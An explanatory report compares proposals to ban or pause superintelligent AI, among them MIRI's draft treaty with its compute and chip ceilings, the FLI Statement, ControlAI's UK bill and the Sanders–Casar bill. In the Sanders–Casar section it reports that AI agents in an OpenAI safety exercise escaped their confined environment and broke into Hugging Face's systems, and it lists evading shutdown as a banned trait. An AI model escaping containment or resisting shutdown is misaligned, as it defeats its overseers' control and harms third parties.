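Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling anybody. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would first have to give the Technical Body an estimate of the computation and access to its code and data. Training could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, had approved it in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body could examine the partly trained model and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities.

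Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The Technical Body could grant exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

Miotti's treaty had the same ceiling but also banned possessing or using any system above it, whereas MIRI's draft lets companies keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, so no government could recall those models. Instead of banning existing models, the draft limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP, which would prevent large modifications.

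The table compares these limits with some well-known models and with the reporting rule in President Biden's revoked order. The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Scher and colleagues cite the other model figures.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Supervision begins under MIRI's draft |
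| 10^23 | Draft's ceiling for further training of existing models |
| 10^24 | Draft's ceiling for new models |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| about 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| about 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI |
| 10^26 | Reporting threshold in Biden's order |
| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |

Grok 4 used about 500 times as much training computation as the draft would allow, based on an estimate by Epoch AI, which knew of no larger training run at the time. The newest frontier models may well have used more, since frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, used more than 10^25 FLOP according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, over ten times the ceiling. While the ceiling stood, new general-purpose models would therefore have to be much smaller than those already in service.

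Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They instead chose a ceiling low enough that they expected models trained with mid-2025 algorithms not to be dangerous, with some margin for progress. Governor Newsom's objection that a size threshold misses dangerous smaller models is weaker against a ceiling this low. But his complaint about the burden on harmless uses is stronger, because anyone who wanted a larger model for any purpose would need a special exception.

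### Sixteen chips

Developers could evade a ceiling on training by training in secret, so Article V also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used to train AI, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work, much as cloud customers already do.

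The choice of 16 follows from the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI. In practice perhaps half of that capacity does useful work, or 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen chips then manage 8 × 10^15, and the time they need to reach each limit is

10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

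An undeclared cluster could thus enter the supervised range in two weeks, but would need four years to reach the ceiling. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week and two years, because they assume an 8-bit format in which the chip works twice as fast. On their figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the ceiling in under three hours.

Several small clusters could also work on the same model. Ten clusters of 16 chips, if they cooperated without losing efficiency, would need about five months instead of four years. The draft limits the memory of undeclared clusters to make this harder, and bans research into better ways of doing it. Barnett (2026), who helped write MIRI's draft, suggests in *The Closing Window* that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers between clusters, though he thinks a competent adversary might hide them.

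Governments would have to find AI chips before they could monitor them. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 12 million H100s were in use worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take two quarters to enter service. Most are in a few very large data centres, which are hard to hide because each H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. Scher and colleagues would have governments register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Officials would work from compulsory declarations, sales records, satellite images and interviews with people who build data centres. They might also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had secretly converted them into data centres.

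The smallest clusters would be the hardest to find. Article V gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. The longer period seems more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect that finding clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult. They also think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The lower number is less than 1 per cent of the world's stock, but it would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips, or for one secret data centre that could exceed the ceiling on training compute within hours.

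New chips are much easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

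### Why limits on computation need limits on research

The ceiling would weaken as algorithms improved. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a model trained with 10^24 FLOP three years from now would be as capable as one that now takes

10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A higher and more uncertain estimate, about sixfold a year, comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate the equivalent after three years would be

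10^24 × 6^3 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

or nearly half of what xAI used for Grok 4. A developer who stayed within the ceiling could match Grok 4 after about five and a half years at the lower rate and three and a half at the higher one. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, which would cut the time to about eighteen months.

The limit on chips would erode in the same way. After three years of threefold annual progress, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one to keep the same protection. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor people with only two to six ordinary computers.

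These calculations assume that progress would continue at the same rate under a ceiling, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help large models more than small ones. Developers may have gained so much because their training runs were growing about fourfold a year, and a ceiling would stop that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats past progress as biased towards large scales. But *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the threefold figure, tested for one form of this effect and found it negligible. If the later work is right, a ceiling of 10^24 would hold for longer than the simple calculation suggests.

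*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found little support for the hope that a ceiling would also slow progress by depriving researchers of the chips they need for experiments. Barnett listed 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the computation behind the paper that introduced each one. Researchers could have made about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2 (2019), or with only eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100, so the draft's limits on training and chips alone would not have required them to report their work.

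Barnett counted published successes but not failed experiments, and many of the papers did not test their ideas on large models. He also did not measure how large each improvement was. His result is therefore compatible with the evidence that the largest gains depend on scale. Under a ceiling, researchers could probably keep making discoveries, but those discoveries might bring smaller gains.

If the limits became less effective gradually, the Technical Body would have time to lower them. A sudden advance like the transformer might not allow that time, and a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, so Scher and colleagues do not rely on hardware limits alone.

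Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or drastically cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, on more efficient AI chips and on better ways of making them. The Technical Body would decide which research could continue under supervision and which to prohibit. No party could fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research.

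The agreement would still allow work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided it did not advance general abilities. That condition could be hard to apply. The transformer, for example, came out of work on machine translation, which looked like an application at the time. Scher and colleagues hope the ban would do little damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field.

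MIRI thinks governments could enforce the ban because so few people can do the banned work. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and track changes in their employment. Governments could pay people to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

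This part of the draft assumes that people do the research, which may be its most outdated assumption. Scher and colleagues were willing to leave existing models in use because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much to advance AI. A year later, Chen and colleagues had built agents that did a narrow kind of AI research on their own. Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate the work.

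### From export controls to military force

The draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines to make them, to countries that refuse to join. Parties would also need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. A country that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, which Scher and colleagues regard as the main incentive to sign. If that was not enough, sanctions and visa bans would follow.

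A party accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on the facilities involved.

A single state could take such action without waiting for the council, against a party or an outsider, on credible evidence that the target was building superintelligence or was about to. Article XII contains several limits on this power:

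- Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and in anything short of an emergency the state must try other measures first.
- The state must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop.
- It may not seek territory or a change of government.

The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

Yudkowsky's 2023 call for airstrikes on rogue data centres had none of these limits. Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat openly because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and a written rule can restrain abuse. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack and the June 2025 Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

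Those precedents involve stronger states attacking a country without nuclear weapons. If the violator were the United States or China, the promise not to retaliate would be very hard to believe, and either country could veto a finding against itself. The legal basis is also open to dispute, because Article XII invokes the UN Charter's right of self-defence. The Charter refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the right permits force before one occurs.

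A party could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It would then face the same threat of force as any other non-party. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

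### The costs and the staged route

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They accept that governments could misuse some of the new powers for authoritarian ends, though they expect a race to superintelligence to carry more of that risk. They write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They do not estimate the size of any of these drawbacks, and argue that the danger of extinction outweighs them.

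Scher and colleagues also made the agreement weaker than it might have been to limit what people would have to give up. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, so a country that decided to defy the agreement could use existing data centres to start a large training run quickly, leaving others little time to react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI.

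The largest obstacle is that no government has proposed anything of the kind. Scher and colleagues repeated in the version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026 that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies until a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support suddenly makes it false. Appendix C of the draft describes how governments might get there in six stages:

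1. The American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration on AI, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips and research, and they start work on verification.
2. They open secure channels and exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and data centres. They also warn each other of major training runs.
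3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking how each side uses its chips.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments direct effort towards alignment and towards problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Developers build superintelligence once the world has solved those problems.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. It still makes the contrast between a halt and incremental regulation less sharp than campaigners on either side suggest, because the first two stages would not require anyone to stop training anything. The main difference from Biden's order is that the US would share information about large training runs and data centres with China. That is a large concession to a rival, but people who oppose a halt could accept it as a way to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. They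 would disagree with MIRI once the two governments began to negotiate a ceiling.

Some incremental rules would prepare for a halt much better than others. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow, steer or stop AI development, because each aim depends on knowing who has chips and how they use them. He makes an exception for rules that rely mainly on legal liability or on companies reporting under their own safety frameworks. By that reasoning, a register of large clusters would help prepare for a halt, while the safety plans and liability provisions in California's vetoed bill would have contributed little.

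Yudkowsky and Soares do not recommend starting with steps that only keep a halt possible. In a note to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The estimates of algorithmic progress give this worry some support. If the first three stages took three years and algorithms improved threefold each year, negotiators would have to set the ceiling at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to make it as strict as 10^24 is now. That is only about four times the level at which the present draft begins supervision.

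## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the bills that followed

Most people who have publicly called for a ban on superintelligence have signed a single sentence, the Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI launched on 22 October 2025. They have not endorsed anything as detailed as MIRI's fifteen articles. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would stay in place until the project had "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that developers would carry it out "safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording. It is FLI's press release for the launch, although the web page is now dated 27 March 2026.

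### What the signatories asked for

The ban would cover development, so it would apply before anyone released a superintelligent system. It could end only after there was both scientific consensus and public support, and even then no government would be obliged to end it. The word "controllably" means scientists would have to agree on control as well as safety. Some researchers hope for a superintelligence that would treat people well without taking orders from them. Even if every scientist agreed that such a system was safe, it would not meet the condition, because nobody would control it.

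The sentence leaves out nearly everything a legislator would need. It does not define superintelligence, set a technical threshold, propose a treaty, or specify who would enforce the ban or decide when the conditions are met. Even if scientific consensus can serve as a test for lifting the ban, someone would have to decide which country's public must agree. The press release defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", but the signed text does not include this definition.

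MIRI's draft agreement would also stop large training runs and some research. A law that only repeated the Statement would affect only companies developing superintelligence. Several companies say they are doing this, so the law might apply to them, but they could start describing their work differently, which would be much easier than changing their research.

### Who signed, and why they could agree

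News outlets reported about 700 signatures on launch day and more than 50,000 a few weeks later. Both figures can be right, because the public could sign online. The larger number shows that the campaign spread, but the early list is better evidence of prominent people's views.

The list of signatories was unusually broad. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, along with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. FLI counted five Nobel laureates, among them Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize.

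These people wanted different things. In the comments Hardin collected, Bengio discussed how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he expects the ban to end. Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", an objection that no safety research could answer. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said experts wanted to ban superintelligence, whereas Russell said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

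On Russell's reading, the Statement resembles the rule that nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator has found it safe. Someone who favours strict national regulation could sign it without accepting MIRI's argument. The signatures are therefore good evidence that people of very different politics oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, but weak evidence of support for a treaty that would close down large training runs.

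On 25 March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its findings quote the Statement alongside FLI's 2023 letter (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*). The Statement specifies no policy, so people who disagree about what to do can cite it. ControlAI, for example, wants a ban on superintelligence but opposes a national ban on data centres.

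### ControlAI and the House of Lords

In Britain, ControlAI has worked through individual parliamentarians, but those who back its call for binding rules have not necessarily committed themselves to a ban. The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath went further on 29 January 2026, when he asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. In the debate that followed, he thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

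Hunt described himself as "no Luddite" and wanted superintelligence to go ahead only if its makers could keep it safe and controllable, a position close to Russell's reading of the Statement. He pointed out that governments had agreed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s, when relations between states were at least as bad as they are now. He also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said a week earlier that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined.

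One of Hunt's precedents came from embryo research. The Warnock committee proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Hunt argued that a country can set a limit before anyone can cross it, and that the British rule later helped the country's researchers. A limit on superintelligence would be harder to apply, because embryologists can count days but nobody has an equally clear measure of how close a model is to the limit.

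Those who replied largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about how to respond. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States under Trump was more likely to obstruct one than to help. She wanted companies to report how they develop and use AI, and to submit to audits. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope", but conceded that it would be even harder to enforce than to agree. The Bishop of Hereford also supported a moratorium.

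Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits as an independent, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He had formed this view after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. He instead supported the commission on the ethics of superintelligence that Baroness Harding had proposed earlier that week. He also called for a consultation on whether the law should require companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. Lord Stevenson, from Hunt's own party, wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

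The government preferred to regulate AI by its uses. Tarassenko recalled that the minister had said so in the House three days earlier, citing the medicines regulator's role in healthcare. Regulation by use does not address a general system that could be dangerous before anyone uses it, and Tarassenko welcomed the approach only for narrower kinds of AI. Debates of this type end without a vote, and the government has not adopted a moratorium since.

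### The bill that ControlAI drafted

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel presented an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by ControlAI. The government declined to back it. Individual MPs rarely get a bill into law without the government's help, so this one matters mainly as an example of how to write a ban. ControlAI's text dates from May or earlier, and the bill Sobel presented may differ in some details.

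ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can defeat or get around the country's armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence, so a system could qualify even if it performed badly at unrelated tasks.

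Nobody would want to wait for proof that a system could do this, so most of the bill deals with what might lead to one:

- **Computing power.** Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one receives and what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it.
- **Dangerous skills.** These are the ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people into doing serious harm, obtain money on a large scale, and develop weapons or other high-risk technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's skills in these areas, for example by filtering its training data.
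- **Automated AI research.** The bill would make it a crime to pursue AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with little human direction.

Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence would also be a crime, as would doing work that recklessly risks creating one. The recklessness rule is the most likely to affect ordinary AI companies. If a company's work materially improved one of the listed skills, a court would presume that the work had posed a substantial risk. Prosecutors would then have to show that the company had ignored the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Failure to take the required precautions would normally be enough to prove this.

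An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order it to destroy the model and the data and code behind it. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. The bill has no exception for safety research, which is a serious problem. Chen and colleagues' agents, which spent up to two days devising and testing ways to make models behave better, would probably have been illegal in Britain unless a person had approved every important stage in advance.

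ControlAI's draft also gives the Home Secretary broad powers to act early. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without revealing their methods to the company. If one of the dangerous skills approached a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. Renewing the order would require a new review and a statement to Parliament.

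The Home Secretary would have a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with arrangements for verification and ways to induce other countries to join. Ministers would have to help convene at least two international meetings a year and report to Parliament on their efforts. A government could fulfil this duty without securing an international agreement. The British ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, whether or not other countries had agreed to one.

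The British ban would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. It would still cover Google DeepMind if its London researchers ran their experiments in American data centres, but the company could avoid it by moving the researchers abroad too. The bill also omits the Statement's two conditions, so the ban would remain until Parliament changed the law, even if scientists and the public came to support building superintelligence.

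### The Sanders–Casar bill

The American bill followed an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been running a safety exercise with more than a thousand AI agents, which got out of their confined environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked both the British and American bills to growing fear of systems escaping human control.

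The sponsors also appealed to the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. The bill would turn something like those promises into law, so a company that objects to the pause has to explain why it made the promise. The companies could fairly reply that they promised to act on their own assessment of the danger, rather than to stop whenever a model passed a fixed size.

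According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. Some reports give the wrong date. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, wrote that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but he had only announced it by then.

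The definition narrowed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release for the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

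Both versions contain an alternative test that covers a system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. The 23 September version also covers a system able to destroy humanity. This closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft agreement.

The bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban prohibits anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding a superintelligence. It also covers systems with what HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* describes as precursor traits. These include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to design, and recursively improving themselves.

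The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the government could adjust each year. That is ten times MIRI's ceiling and a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's old order. During the pause, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

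This way of ending the pause gives the president a lot of influence over it, because he would appoint the head of the department. A president who disliked the bill could fill the posts quickly and write weak rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave some posts empty. The end of the pause depends on whether an office is ready, whereas the Statement at least ties the end of its ban to whether the technology is safe, even if nobody knows how to measure that.

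Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could people working outside any company. The sponsors compare these prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees without decision-making power could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which would allow the government to permanently dissolve the company.

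The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls. Its ban and pause would take effect before any such agreement was reached. Even if ControlAI is right that a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence on its own, a pause at 10^25 operations would stop American companies from making ordinary improvements to useful models while their foreign competitors carried on.

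Some employees of those companies support the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it in statements quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. The same report considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

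Those odds have since improved a little. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, and the next day Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors in the House, called for the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on its first day in power. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that she holds no leadership post on her committees. Both bills were still in committee in early November and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto either bill if it passed, and his administration has already ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

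### Would these texts ban a model that already exists?

The best frontier models now beat most people at many cognitive tasks but still do badly at some. Whether a ban would cover such a model depends on which people it has to beat, and at how many tasks.

Suppose that testers agreed on a list of 100 cognitive tasks. A model beats the typical adult at 80 of them, the typical professional at 55, and every living person at 20. These numbers are invented, but a model with this sort of profile would get very different treatment under the various definitions:

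| Text | Test for superintelligence | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's release, by Hardin | Outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | No: it beats everyone at only 20 |
| First summary by Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
| Sanders–Casar bill as introduced | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Yes, if "human" means a typical adult or professional; no, if it means the best person |
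| ControlAI's bill | Can seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities | Probably not, but its score does not settle the matter |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Almost certainly not |

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. If the testers added 60 tasks on which the model did badly, such as managing a long project in an unfamiliar workplace, the same model would beat the typical adult at only half of the 160 and would no longer exceed human performance at "most" of them. A developer would therefore want the added tasks counted, and a prosecutor would object.

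A Republican senator, Josh Hawley, had already approached the problem differently in September 2025. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would have the government assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, can work on their own for long periods, and might modify themselves to escape human control. If a system must meet all of these criteria, the bill might not cover the invented model, despite its high scores. Whether a model is covered matters much less under Hawley's bill, because coverage leads to an assessment rather than a prison sentence.

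Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the meaning of "human" could decide whether a model must be destroyed. A company could keep offering a model classed only as advanced AI during the pause, but could not retrain it. If the model is classed as a superintelligence, nobody may possess it, and the new department would supervise its destruction. A court could move a popular chatbot from the first category to the second by ruling that "human" means an ordinary adult.

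The bill could also cover today's models without any test of intelligence. GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 operations in 2023, so the pause would apply to it and to the larger models that followed. The ban on precursor traits might apply too. The Hugging Face attack was an unauthorised cyberattack, so the model behind it would presumably be illegal on that ground alone, however it compared with people at other tasks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* distinguishes superintelligence from "today's AI chatbots", as most people do, but the bill's additional provisions make that distinction much less reassuring for the companies.

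ControlAI's bill would have a similar effect. An existing model would probably not count as a superintelligence, although one that could break into police or military computers might come close. Training its successor would be risky for the developer, because better general models also tend to be better at writing code, which makes them better at cyberattacks. If the new model were materially better at hacking, the presumption of substantial risk would apply, even if the developer had been trying to improve something else.

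### The charge of vagueness

An obvious objection is that nobody should face decades in prison under a definition that experts cannot agree how to apply. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Even the sponsors do not always describe superintelligence the same way. Casar said in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* that it is AI so powerful that it goes "beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". But a system could outperform people at most tasks and still switch off when told, and a simple computer virus can be very hard to stop.

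Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, concedes that people dispute the definition but relays a reply to the objection from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He points out that laws often regulate categories whose limits need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

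Yampolskiy is right that the law can work with fuzzy categories. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care without a formula, for example, but they have centuries of cases to guide them, and they would have none for superintelligence. His second, better argument is that a definition covering only proven superintelligence would be clear but useless, so an effective ban has to cover some systems that are not superintelligent. This is a reason to define the banned systems broadly, but the definition still has to be clear.

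The drafters have tried to make the boundary clearer by leaving the details to experts. Under ControlAI's text, an improvement in a dangerous skill is material if a qualified evaluator would see a meaningful increase, and ministers could specify which tests count as evidence. Before setting precautions, ministers would have to publish their reasoning and explain why the rules go no further than necessary. They would review that reasoning at least every six months. In the United States, a company could find out how the law applied to it by applying to the new department for a charter. These arrangements would help a cautious company stay within the law, but they would let officials decide much of what is banned.

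Tarassenko, who opposed a moratorium, offered the Lords a definition that avoids some of these problems. He took it from a Google DeepMind paper that ranks AI on five levels, from the ability of an unskilled person up to a system that outperforms everyone. The paper also separates general systems from narrow ones, some of which are already superhuman. Tarassenko's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A ban on superhuman AI would outlaw it unless the ban covered only general systems.

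That definition is clearer than "most domains", and it would not cover AlphaFold or today's chatbots. But it would apply only once a general system outperforms everyone, and if MIRI is right about the danger, such a system may already be beyond control when an inspector identifies it. A ban that guards against that possibility has to cover something inspectors can recognise earlier. Miotti and MIRI both chose a ceiling of 10^24 operations. Sanders and Casar chose 10^25, but only until their department opens. ControlAI set no number and left ministers to decide which improvements are too dangerous.

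## The case for continuing with step-by-step rules

Some people who fear superintelligence think campaigning for a ban is a poor use of the next few years. They would rather have governments require companies to disclose their risks, test their models and admit inspectors, and then tighten the rules as governments learn more. A country can adopt such rules on its own, and its legislature may be willing to audit AI laboratories even if it would never close them.

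### Why people who share the fear want smaller rules

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He does not think the risk is fixed, like a throw of "grim cosmic dice". If he is right, any rule that makes developers more careful lowers the risk, even if nobody stops building.

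MIRI would reply that care is not enough when nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Amodei asserts with little argument that AI can be built safely, and he has an obvious commercial interest in the claim. But smaller rules would be worthwhile even if he is wrong about superintelligence, because good security and honest testing would reduce the danger from the models that come before it.

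Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a more political case. He wrote in March 2025 on his policy blog, *Threading the Needle*, about "the early death of international AI governance" and why "the stars might never align" for preventive agreements between states. A month earlier he had called the 2023 playbook for safety policy obsolete because politics had changed. He is also wary of large national schemes, and suggested in July 2025 that governments might not be ready to regulate AI comprehensively. His arguments therefore count against the treaty campaign more than they support any particular law.

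State lawmakers have more practical reasons. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Fiefia's plan to bring back a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The bill would give some officials practice at reading safety reports and judging whether a company had told them everything, though it would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

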